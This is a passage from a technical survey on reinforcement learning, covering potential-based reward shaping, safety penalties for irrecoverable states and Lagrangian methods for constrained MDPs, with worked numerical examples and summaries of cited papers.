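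V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ w/(1−γ)

Splitting the penalty in this way can improve the bound a great deal. Suppose a warehouse robot pays a toll of 0.5 when it enters the loading dock and gets 0.5 back when it leaves, with γ = 0.9. The added rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5, so without a split the bound is 1 × 10 = 10, which is as large as any return can be. Now set Φ to −0.5 in the dock and 0 on the warehouse floor:

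| Move | Added reward | Potential part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor to dock | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| dock to dock | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| dock to floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| floor to floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remainder is a penalty of 0.05 for every step that ends in the dock. It arises because discounting makes a later refund worth less than the toll. The penalty varies between 0 and 0.05, so the robot can lose at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

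No other potential can improve this figure, because the loss can occur. Suppose a step earns 0.55 if it ends in the dock and 0.5 if it ends on the floor. A robot that starts on the floor, moves to the dock and stays there earns 5.5 minus the toll of 0.5, which is 5. Staying on the floor also earns 5, so the robot may choose the floor and lose 0.5.

For larger problems, a linear programme can find the potential that minimises w. It needs the added rewards and a list of possible moves, but not the transition probabilities or the true rewards. In an episodic task, Φ must be zero at the end of the episode and the range must include 0, since the agent receives no remainder after the episode ends. Otherwise, a remainder of 0.1 at every step would have a range of zero and seem harmless, even though it encourages the agent to prolong the episode.

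A penalty meant to change behaviour cannot be purely potential-based. To keep a robot out of the dock, a penalty must lower the return of policies that go there more than that of policies that stay away, but a potential lowers both equally. This remains true if the state includes the cost accumulated so far. In the example, only the rent deters the robot. The toll of 0.5 alone does not outweigh an extra 0.1 of reward per step in the dock, so the robot will stay there permanently.

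### Potentials that depend on actions or time

Advice often concerns actions, as in "turn right here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore allowed potentials of the form Φ(s,a), with a shaping reward of γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). The discounted sum of these rewards still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s,a), which depends on the action, so the agent must add Φ(s,a) back to its learned values before comparing actions. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that action bonuses without this difference form, such as a multiple of an action's log-probability under another policy, do not cancel and may change the optimal policy.

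Devlin and Kudenko (2012) let the potential change over time, with a shaping reward of γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The discounted sum of these rewards telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) if the agent uses the same version of the potential when it arrives in a state and when it leaves. Bahrpeyma describes how this can fail in algorithms that store and reuse old experience. If the algorithm updates only the arrival term of a stored step, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both terms restores the potential-based form, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

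Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) combined the two extensions in dynamic potential-based advice, a method meant to convert any advice into a safe shaping reward. The method learns a potential Φₜ(s,a) whose differences approximate the advice. Because the potential started at zero, they concluded that the agent had nothing to add back.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues identified the mistake. From step t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s,a), not −Φ₀(s,a), so starting Φ at zero protects only the first choice. They tested the method on a grid of four squares, with advice that led away from the goal. An agent without advice learned the shortest route, but the advised agent never did, even when it explored more. Adding Φₜ(s,a) back fixed this, but when the advice was good, the corrected method learned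 more slowly than an agent without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the true values and the values of the advice separately and combines them only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, so the advice cannot bias the final policy. In the experiments, PIES overcame bad advice on the small grid and learned faster with good advice on a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned the decay to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight decayed over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who cannot tell good advice from bad would not know which decay rate to choose.

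### Exploration bonuses and learned potentials

Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states are harder to convert, because they usually depend on everything the agent has seen during training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that preserve the best policy by subtracting each bonus later. One method, PBIM, subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode. A more general method, generalized reward matching, can subtract each bonus after a chosen delay.

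Cancelling bonuses with later deductions is impractical in long episodes. A deduction that cancels a bonus from N steps earlier must be 1/γᴺ times as large as the bonus, or about 23,000 times as large when γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. PBIM never scored a point. PIES did well at first, but its performance dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

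ADOPS alters a bonus only when the bonus would reverse the agent's preferences. It estimates each action's true return and bonus return separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on true reward but looks better with the bonus, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. It makes the opposite correction for good actions. The total bonus may still depend on the agent's actions, so the result need not be potential-based. This does not contradict the converse, which concerns terms chosen without knowledge of the task, because ADOPS uses the task's values.

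The proof assumes exact values and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy when a nearby one is clearly better. Neural networks only estimate these values, and their estimates are especially poor early in training. A variant that introduces the correction gradually gave the best results, and its final score was significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus's (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

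Some recent systems learn the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) presents a method that keeps improving a potential throughout training. Its guarantee relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem and zero terminal potentials. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, rewards the change in an estimate of the final outcome, which is a potential difference with γ = 1. The TACO paper treats the theorem as a "soundness argument" and not as a full guarantee, partly because the training algorithm normalises rewards instead of adding the potential step by step.

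### Learning speed and imperfect training

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can help only by making that policy easier to find. Ng and colleagues suggested using V*, the best return obtainable from each state, as a potential. The expected shaped reward is then zero for an optimal action and minus the action gap for any other action. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore act optimally, however long the effective horizon.

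The agent is still trying to learn V*, so designers have to approximate it. On a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a scale η. For positive η, they prove convergence only when η is below (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The best scale across 40 Atari games was about 2, which their theorem does not cover.

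Wiewiora (2003) showed that shaping tabular Q-learning with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as starting every action value in state s at Φ(s), provided that the agent chooses actions by comparing values within a state. The potential thus serves as an initial estimate of the action values, which experience gradually corrects.

A good potential can still fail if it does not suit the initial action values. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. With initial action values of 0 the agent learned quickly, but with initial values of 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When every action starts at 1, each one the agent tries turns out worse than its initial value, so the agent has to try them all. When every action starts at −1, even a poor action can turn out better than its initial value, and the agent keeps repeating it. Adding a constant to the potential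 of every non-terminal state can correct the mismatch, but it may also make ending the episode look too attractive or too unattractive.

Discounting can also penalise small steps forward. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.50 to 0.55 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.50 = −0.005. The theorem still holds because later rewards make up for this penalty, but an agent early in training has not yet learned about those rewards.

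Two agents with different potentials can end up with different policies if training stops early, even though the same policy is optimal for both. Large potentials are especially risky with neural networks. If Φ is around 1,000, a 1% error in the learned values is about 10, which is as large as the highest possible true return at γ = 0.9.

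## How large a penalty keeps an agent out of forbidden states

A penalty for falling can stop a robot from driving off the edge of a loading dock if the penalty outweighs what the robot gains by heading for the edge. Potential-based shaping cannot have this effect, because it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. In deterministic MDPs where failure cannot be delayed for long, a finite penalty is always enough, and raising it further causes no further loss of return.

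### Irrecoverable states

Forbidding only failure comes too late, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a robot is moving at 3 squares per step, can reduce its speed by 1 at each step, and has 2 free squares in front of an edge. Even if it brakes at once, it moves 2 squares, then 1 more, and falls. The robot's state before braking is already irrecoverable, meaning that no sequence of actions can prevent failure. A state is recoverable if some policy can avoid failure forever from that state, and the viability kernel is the set of all recoverable states.

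Every state in the kernel has at least one action that leads to another state in the kernel, so an agent that starts inside can stay inside. The best safe policy is therefore an optimal policy of a smaller MDP, which contains only the kernel and the actions that keep the agent there. A safety filter that blocked exactly the other actions would give the same return as an ideal penalty. But the designer of such a filter has to know the kernel, and therefore a good deal about the dynamics, while the designer of a penalty only has to recognise failure when it happens.

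### A penalty at every step after failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a sufficient penalty for deterministic MDPs. In their set-up failure is permanent, and a failed agent receives −C at every step. Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and suppose that failure comes at most H steps after the action that makes it inevitable. At best, such an action brings H rewards of r_max and then −C for ever:

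[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1−γ)

A safe action leads to a state in the kernel. The agent can then stay in the kernel and earn at least r_min per step, for a total of at least r_min/(1−γ). The safe action is always worth more if the first total is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Above this threshold, an optimal policy that starts in the kernel never leaves it. (Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state, one step after the action that leads there. On their count, the exponent should strictly be H + 1.)

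With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1/γᴴ − 1. It depends heavily on the discount factor, as the figures for H = 10 show:

| Discount factor | Threshold for C | Discounted total from the moment of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

At γ = 0.5, a penalty 10 steps away has 1/1,024 of its full weight, so it must be very large to change the agent's choice. As γ approaches 1, the total in the last column approaches 10, because the penalty then only has to cancel ten rewards of 1.

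No lower threshold works for every MDP with these rewards. If staying safe earns 0 at every step and heading for failure earns 1, the two options have equal returns when the penalty is at the threshold. Most tasks need a smaller penalty. Suppose that at γ = 0.9 the robot can move slowly and earn 0.6 per step, or drive towards a distant edge and earn 1 per step for 10 steps, then nothing after the fall. Driving returns 6.51 and moving slowly returns 6, so the unpenalised robot drives off the edge. A penalty of C = 0.15 is enough to stop it, because the robot already loses all later rewards when it falls. If moving slowly earned 0.66 per step, no penalty would be needed.

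### Why larger penalties cost no further return

In this example the return is 6 for every C above 0.147, so the loss stays at 0.51. The basic inequality for fixed penalties allows a loss of up to 3,490 at λ = 1,000, because falling has a discounted cost of 3.49, counting 1 for each step after the fall. The actual loss stops growing once the agent follows the safe policy, which has a cost of zero, because a larger penalty then doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

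Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is enough in all deterministic systems where the time from an irrecoverable state to failure has a fixed upper limit. Above that penalty, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and has the highest return of all safe policies. The whole loss then comes from the constraint, and the suboptimality is zero.

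The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value of a state inside the kernel is at least the best safe return from there. An agent outside the kernel must incur the penalty within the time limit, so values outside fall without bound as the penalty grows. At some finite penalty, every action that can lead out of the kernel is therefore worth less than every action that keeps the agent inside. For that penalty and any larger one, the optimal policy stays inside the kernel, and the values there no longer depend on the penalty.

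Massiani and colleagues apply the penalty once, when the agent enters a failure state, and the agent receives no reward afterwards. With 10 steps to failure and γ = 0.9, their formula gives a threshold of about 23, while that of Thomas and colleagues gives a total of about 19. Most of this gap arises because the exponent in the second formula has one fewer step. If H counts from the unsafe action in both formulas, the thresholds are 19.7 and 18.7. The remaining difference of 1 is a final reward that Massiani and colleagues include for the failure state itself.

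A one-off penalty must be larger if the agent can keep collecting reward after it fails. In the worst case, the penalty must outweigh a full return of 1/(1−γ), so the threshold rises to 1/[(1−γ)γᴴ], or 28.7 in the same example. The theorem applies only to a cost budget of zero, since a fixed penalty generally cannot enforce a budget that permits some risk.

### Rewards that raise the threshold

The wording of the task reward can matter more than the danger of the environment. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest sufficient one-off penalty for a simulated satellite with a radial thruster, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used γ = 0.6, a grid of 401 × 301 states and several reward functions:

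| Reward function | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target position, 0 otherwise | any above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target position at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for high speed, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward function also gives positive rewards to a satellite that is speeding past the target towards certain failure. The third gives large negative rewards for some safe manoeuvres, so failing early can score better because it ends them. A penalty must therefore be larger when irrecoverable states earn positive rewards or when recoverable states earn negative ones.

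Negative rewards inside the kernel can also make the required penalty fall and then rise as the discount factor increases. In another example, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches the far end, 5 seconds away, but +1 per second while falling, which takes 1 second. The formula of Massiani and colleagues gives the exact threshold here. A very short-sighted robot, with a planning time scale of 0.2 seconds, needs a penalty of 59. The threshold falls to about 4.2 at a time scale of 1.5 seconds and then rises towards 6, because a more patient robot takes into account the negative rewards from the whole crossing.

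Penalising failure earlier is usually the easiest way to lower the required penalty. If one irrecoverable state always leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the one that comes first. At γ = 0.5, detecting the failure after 5 steps instead of 10 reduces the threshold for C from 1,023 to 31.

A designer can also use a penalty to find the kernel. If the task reward is 0 everywhere, any positive penalty makes the value 0 for recoverable states and negative for all others. But the negative values can be very close to 0. In the satellite example, the best move out of the kernel had a value of −0.0054, which a neural network could easily estimate as 0.

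### When failure can take arbitrarily long

In a finite deterministic MDP, the number of steps from an irrecoverable state to failure is at most the number of irrecoverable states. If the agent could return to the same irrecoverable state, it could repeat the loop for ever and never fail, which contradicts the definition of irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues call safety "essentially trivial" in deterministic problems small enough for a table, and concentrate on continuous ones. Still, the guaranteed threshold can be very high, at about 23,400 per step with 1,000 irrecoverable states and γ = 0.99.

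With infinitely many states, there may be no penalty that is large enough. Suppose the robot can choose a ramp of any length, earns 1 per step on the ramp and falls off at the end. At γ = 0.9, even with a penalty of C = 1 million, a ramp of 140 steps is worth more than a safe return of 6. If C is larger, the robot can still beat the safe return by choosing a longer ramp.

The same difficulty arises in many standard models of physical systems. Engineers usually assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, which means that the velocities at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. For example, a ball might roll away from the top of a ridge at 1 metre per second for each metre of distance from the top. It then takes 6.9 seconds to get 1 metre away if it starts 0.001 metres from the top, and 13.8 seconds if it starts a thousand times closer. A system that starts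 just outside the kernel can therefore take arbitrarily long to fail, and the gap in value that the proof relies on disappears at the boundary.

Massiani and colleagues' theorem does not cover such systems in continuous time. They argue that the problem often lies in the model, because Lipschitz models can predict arbitrarily long times to failure that nobody observes in practice. Their satellite model also violates the assumption until they divide its states into a finite grid. They leave a condition for continuous value functions as an open problem.

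### When some risk is unavoidable

With random dynamics, every action may have some chance of leading to failure. In that case the viability kernel is empty and no policy is certain to be safe. The natural goal is then to minimise the probability of failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that every finite MDP has a single policy that achieves this minimum from every state.

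A penalty deters an agent from taking an extra risk only if the expected penalty exceeds the extra reward, so smaller risks need larger penalties for the same extra reward. If a shortcut earns 1 more unit of reward and raises the probability of failure by 0.001, the penalty must exceed 1,000. For switching between controllers under random dynamics, *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bases the reward on the lowest probability of any n-step path. This can be as small as bⁿ, where b is the smallest non-zero transition probability, or one in ten billion when b = 0.1 and n = 10.

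Under discounting, even an arbitrarily large penalty may not minimise the probability of failure. Suppose policy A fails on the next step with probability 0.5 and is safe from then on, while policy B is certain to fail after 100 steps. At γ = 0.9, a one-off penalty P lowers the expected return of A by 0.45P but that of B by only about 0.00003P. Raising P therefore strengthens the agent's preference for B, even though B is more likely to fail. This cannot happen in deterministic problems with a non-empty kernel, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty.

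Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics in an appendix. They call an action safe if the best policy afterwards fails with probability below p, and assume that every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their threshold is valid only if qγᴴ is larger than p. But they remark that q can never exceed p, and in that case no penalty satisfies the condition.

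The method works if there is a clear gap between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose safe actions carry a risk of at most 1%, while every unsafe action leads to failure within 10 steps with probability at least 50%. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the same derivation gives a threshold of about 5.0 for C, compared with 1.87 in the deterministic case.

When zero risk is possible, the loss in return stops growing with the penalty once the agent is safe. Otherwise, a larger penalty may lead the agent to give up a great deal of reward for a tiny reduction in risk. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm the return here and suggest limiting the risk instead.

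### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study tasks with unavoidable risk in which every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe goal state. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, for any task rewards within a given range. Their bounds on this penalty depend on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time a policy can take to reach a goal state. The controllability κ is the smallest non-zero difference between two policies in their probability of ending in an unsafe state.

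A short argument shows why these two numbers are enough. Leave out discounting, consider only policies that are certain to finish, and let the task rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over an episode, a riskier policy can earn at most D more in task rewards than a safer one. It is also at least κ more likely to pay the penalty P, which costs it at least κP in expectation. The safer policy is therefore better whenever

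P > D/κ

If episodes last up to 20 steps on average and the policies' failure rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, any penalty above 400 is enough. A particular task may need a much smaller penalty. For example, if a risky route earns 15 and fails 10% of the time, while a safer route earns 12 and fails 5% of the time, any penalty above 60 makes the safer route better.

A penalty below the Minmax value fails for at least one task in the range, but not for all of them. For example, if the only task reward is 1 for reaching a safe goal, the return equals the probability of ending safely, so an agent that maximises it also minimises the risk, even without a penalty.

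Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large problems. In practice, they estimate a penalty from the values the agent learns during training. The latest version of the method, described in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), uses the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. This adds no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. However, it is a heuristic, because early value estimates may be poor and the difference may be smaller than the penalty the task requires.

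In one of the 2024 experiments, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into lava, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the probability that it would slip. The agent learned a short route past the lava when it rarely slipped and a longer, safer one when it slipped more often. It still failed more often as the slip probability rose, because it started next to the lava.

They also tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, where they combined it with the standard algorithm TRPO. The resulting policies were safer than those of the competing methods, including constrained ones with a cost limit of zero. The safer policies earned less reward because the task rewarded every movement towards the goal and they took detours. Papers on constrained learning often allow a cost of about 25 in such tasks, so good results in those papers do not imply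 that a method can avoid hazards altogether.

### Large penalties during training

The theorems concern optimal policies, and a penalty that does not reduce the final policy's return can still slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents with a range of penalties on a small chain of states. Penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and very large ones lengthened training. Massiani and colleagues likewise warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, although the designer can rarely compute it.

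Thomas and colleagues tested their threshold in an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and trains on simulated sequences of 10 steps, so that it can foresee failures. SMBPO sets C from the formula, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. The guarantee above assumes an exact model, but SMBPO has to learn its model, so the agent still fails at times during training.

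Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid failed if they fell over, and a version of Cheetah failed if its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the rewards, because it would have encouraged safety by itself. They ran every algorithm five times, with γ = 0.99 for SMBPO, and compared the return with the total number of failures during training.

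SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four model-free safe-learning algorithms, with a fraction of their failures. The same model-based algorithm with C = 0 learned about as quickly but failed more often. The second comparison isolates the penalty's effect better, since the first also reflects the advantage of having a model. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, higher values substantially reduced failures but slowed the growth in reward.

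Massiani and colleagues also cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods found useful policies that respected the constraints, and outperformed the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*. In the Ant-Circle experiment, by contrast, neither of two fixed penalties worked. Neither result tests the theorem, because a neural network that learns a lower value for an irrecoverable state may also change its estimates for safe states nearby. It is an open question whether some finite penalty guarantees safety for such agents.

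### Penalties combined with entropy regularisation

No finite penalty can make an entropy-regularised agent perfectly safe, but a larger one makes fatal actions rarer. Suppose the agent chooses between one safe and one fatal action, and the safe action's value is higher by G. The agent then takes the fatal action with probability 1/(1 + e^(G/τ)), where τ is the strength of regularisation. To keep this probability below 0.001, G must be at least 6.9τ. The required G is proportional to τ, so a penalty that is sufficient at one level of regularisation can fail at a higher one. Even at 0.001 per step, the chance of failure over 100 such steps is about 10%.

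In their 2025 paper on entropy regularisation, Massiani and colleagues found the same effect on a grid with a cliff, where raising τ eventually overcame any fixed penalty. A large enough penalty still makes the most probable action safe, so they tested their trained agents by having them always take that action.

Policies trained with more entropy also coped better with disturbances. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, so an agent that must avoid the cliff can vary its behaviour less there. Entropy regularisation rewards varied behaviour, and so encourages the agent to keep its distance. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, with a penalty of 90 for tilting 90° or more from upright. The reward encouraged the agent to lean towards 40°, an angle its motor could not hold. They trained 25 agents without noise at each value of τ, then tested them with random noise of up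 to half the motor's range added to the most probable action. Agents trained at τ = 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those trained at τ = 0.5 avoided it in almost all.

The results for the Hopper robot, again with noise of up to half the range, were similar but less regular. The success rate rose from 31% at τ = 0.1 to 95% at τ = 0.9, then fell to 83% at τ = 1. Returns without noise declined in both tasks as τ increased. The pendulum stayed closer to upright and further from its target angle. The Hopper moved more slowly, and at high values of τ some agents learned to stand still.

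## Cost budgets and the return lost by obeying them

The penalties in the previous section were meant to reduce cost to zero. For costs such as energy use or delay, a designer usually accepts some and sets a budget b for the total. Obeying the budget lowers the best possible return from OPT to OPT(b), and the loss depends on how steeply OPT(b) falls as b shrinks. That slope is the Lagrange multiplier λ*, the penalty coefficient at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value.

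### The linear programme

In terms of the occupancy measure μ, a constrained MDP is the following linear programme:

- maximise 1/(1−γ) × Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a)
- subject to 1/(1−γ) × Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ b
- with the flow condition in every state, and μ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) write the same programme for returns multiplied by 1−γ and note that solving it directly requires the transition probabilities. In the fast/slow example, the flow condition reduces to μ(fast) + μ(slow) = 1. With b = 5, the solution is the earlier policy, which plays fast half the time and earns 8.

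The programme also covers policies that use their whole history. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that each has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy.

The linear programme also implies that OPT(b) is a concave function of b. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for budgets b₁ and b₂, the agent can follow π₁ with probability m and π₂ otherwise, choosing once at the start. Its expected cost is then at most m b₁ + (1−m) b₂, and its return is m OPT(b₁) + (1−m) OPT(b₂). The best policy for the budget m b₁ + (1−m) b₂ does at least as well, so OPT(b) is concave, and each further budget cut of the same size reduces the optimal return by at least as much as the one before.

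In the three-action example, where "medium" earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.5, the best return is 6 at b = 0, 9 at b = 5 and 10 at b = 10, and it rises linearly between these budgets. The slopes are 0.6 and 0.2, which are also the values of λ at which the penalised agent switched actions.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints (not counting μ ≥ 0). A constrained MDP with a single budget has one flow constraint per state and one budget constraint. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action with positive occupancy, so at most one further action can have positive occupancy. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision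 Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar result for long-run averages. With K cost constraints, the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of states.

Forbidding randomisation can greatly reduce the return. At b = 9.9, the best policy in the fast/slow example plays fast 99% of the time and has a return of 9.96, while the only deterministic policy within the budget always plays slow and has a return of 6. Good deterministic policies can also be hard to find. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet a set of constraints is NP-hard. The proof gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen vertex of a graph with N vertices, and uses two constraints to fix the total at 1/(1−γᴺ). A deterministic policy achieves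 this total only if it visits every vertex once before returning to the chosen one, so an efficient check would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete. If the agent may randomise, the same check is a linear programme.

Designers still have reasons to avoid randomised policies, which are harder to explain and reproduce. A fixed timetable sometimes does almost as well, though it requires keeping track of the time step. In the fast/slow example with b = 5, the robot can play fast for six steps, slow for five, fast for one and slow from then on. Every run then has a cost of 4.9994 and a return of 7.9998.

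The best policy also depends on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is optimal from every state. The same post gives an example, restated here with its second reward converted to a cost. Only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, for reward 0 and cost 0.5, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. An agent on the right earns 1 at no cost. With a budget of 0.5, an agent that always starts on the left must stay there. If it instead starts on the right a quarter of the time, it can move right in one in three of its starts on the left. Its expected cost from the left is then 0.67, which exceeds the budget, but the starts on the right have no cost and bring the average down to 0.5.

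### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian combines return and budget in one score:

L(π,λ) = V_r(π) − λ[V_c(π) − b]

This is the penalised return plus the constant λb, so maximising it for a fixed λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Let d(λ) be the highest value that any policy achieves. For a policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as high as the return. Hence d(λ) ≥ OPT(b) for every λ ≥ 0. In the fast/slow example with b = 5, d(λ) is the larger of 10 − 5λ, from always fast, and 6 + 5λ, from always slow:

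| λ | Best action | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 10 |
| 0.2 | fast | 9 |
| 0.4 | tie | 8 |
| 0.6 | slow | 9 |
| 1 | slow | 11 |

Every value in the last column is an upper bound on OPT(5), so solving one penalised problem is enough to limit how far a constrained policy can be from optimal. At λ = 0.3 the bound is 8.5, so a policy that stays within the budget and earns 7.6 is at most 0.9 below OPT(5). The true gap is 0.4. If the optimiser may have missed the best penalised score by up to δ, the bound rises by δ.

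The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises d(λ). It has one unknown per constraint, however many states there are, and d is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines. Paternain and colleagues solve it by repeatedly training an agent on the penalised reward, then raising λ if the agent overspends and lowering it if the agent has budget left. The always-fast policy overspends by 5, so if each update adds 0.01 times the overspending, λ rises from 0 to 0.4 in eight updates. At λ = 0.4 fast and slow tie, so λ alone does not determine how the agent should mix them.

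### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of d(λ) and OPT(b). For non-convex problems it can be positive, and a constrained MDP is not convex in the action probabilities. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) constructs one in which the return is not concave and the policies within the budget do not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is nevertheless zero under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must cost strictly less than the budget, so that the Slater slack ζ is positive. (This is Slater's condition.) For a single budget, the argument goes as follows:

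1. Return and cost are linear in μ, by the earlier derivation, which needs bounded rewards and costs.
2. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so mixing two policies as above shows that OPT(b) is concave.
3. By Slater's condition, some budgets smaller than b are also achievable. A concave function has a supporting line with finite slope at such an interior point, so there is a λ* with OPT(b′) ≤ OPT(b) + λ*(b′ − b) for every budget b′. A larger budget never lowers the best return, so λ* can't be negative.
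4. Any policy π earns at most OPT(V_c(π)). Setting b′ = V_c(π) in step 3 gives V_r(π) ≤ OPT(b) + λ*[V_c(π) − b], which rearranges to L(π,λ*) ≤ OPT(b).
5. This holds for every policy, so d(λ*) ≤ OPT(b). Since d(λ*) is also at least OPT(b), the two are equal.

Paternain and colleagues cover steps 3 to 5 by citing the Fenchel–Moreau theorem from convex analysis. For finite MDPs, linear programming duality gives a zero gap even without Slater's condition, as long as some policy meets the budget. Their proof also applies to continuous states and actions.

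The result was tested on a grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap fell to practically zero. The gap shrank more slowly when a single policy-gradient step replaced the exact solution. In both cases, the agent learned to use the safe bridge.

### How large the multiplier can be

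Strong duality leads directly to a bound on λ*. Let π̄ be any policy that costs strictly less than the budget. Since OPT(b) = d(λ*), and d(λ*) is at least L(π̄,λ*),

OPT(b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*[b − V_c(π̄)]

and therefore

λ* ≤ [OPT(b) − V_r(π̄)] / [b − V_c(π̄)]

In the fast/slow example, the always-slow policy has a return of 6 and a slack of 5, so the bound is (8 − 6)/5 = 0.4, which is exact. A worse reference policy gives a weaker bound. If the robot could also stand idle, earning nothing at no cost, the always-idle policy would give a bound of (8 − 0)/5 = 1.6.

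Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, use a version that does not require OPT(b). The difference in return is at most 1/(1−γ), and the policy with the lowest cost has slack ζ, so

λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)ζ)

A designer can compute ζ by training an agent to minimise cost alone. In the example, ζ = 5, so this bound is 10/5 = 2, which is five times the true multiplier. Primal-dual algorithms, which update the policy and λ together, use such a bound to limit the range of λ. Jain and colleagues set the upper limit at twice the bound, which would be 4 here.

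The crude bound tends to infinity as the slack vanishes, and the true multiplier sometimes does too. Suppose the robot can choose any speed, and a cost of x per step gives a reward of 0.6 + 0.4√x. A tiny budget then buys a disproportionate amount of reward. The best return is 6 + 4√(b/10), and λ* is its slope:

| Budget b | True λ* | Bound from always slow | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 2 |
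| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 40 | 10,000 |

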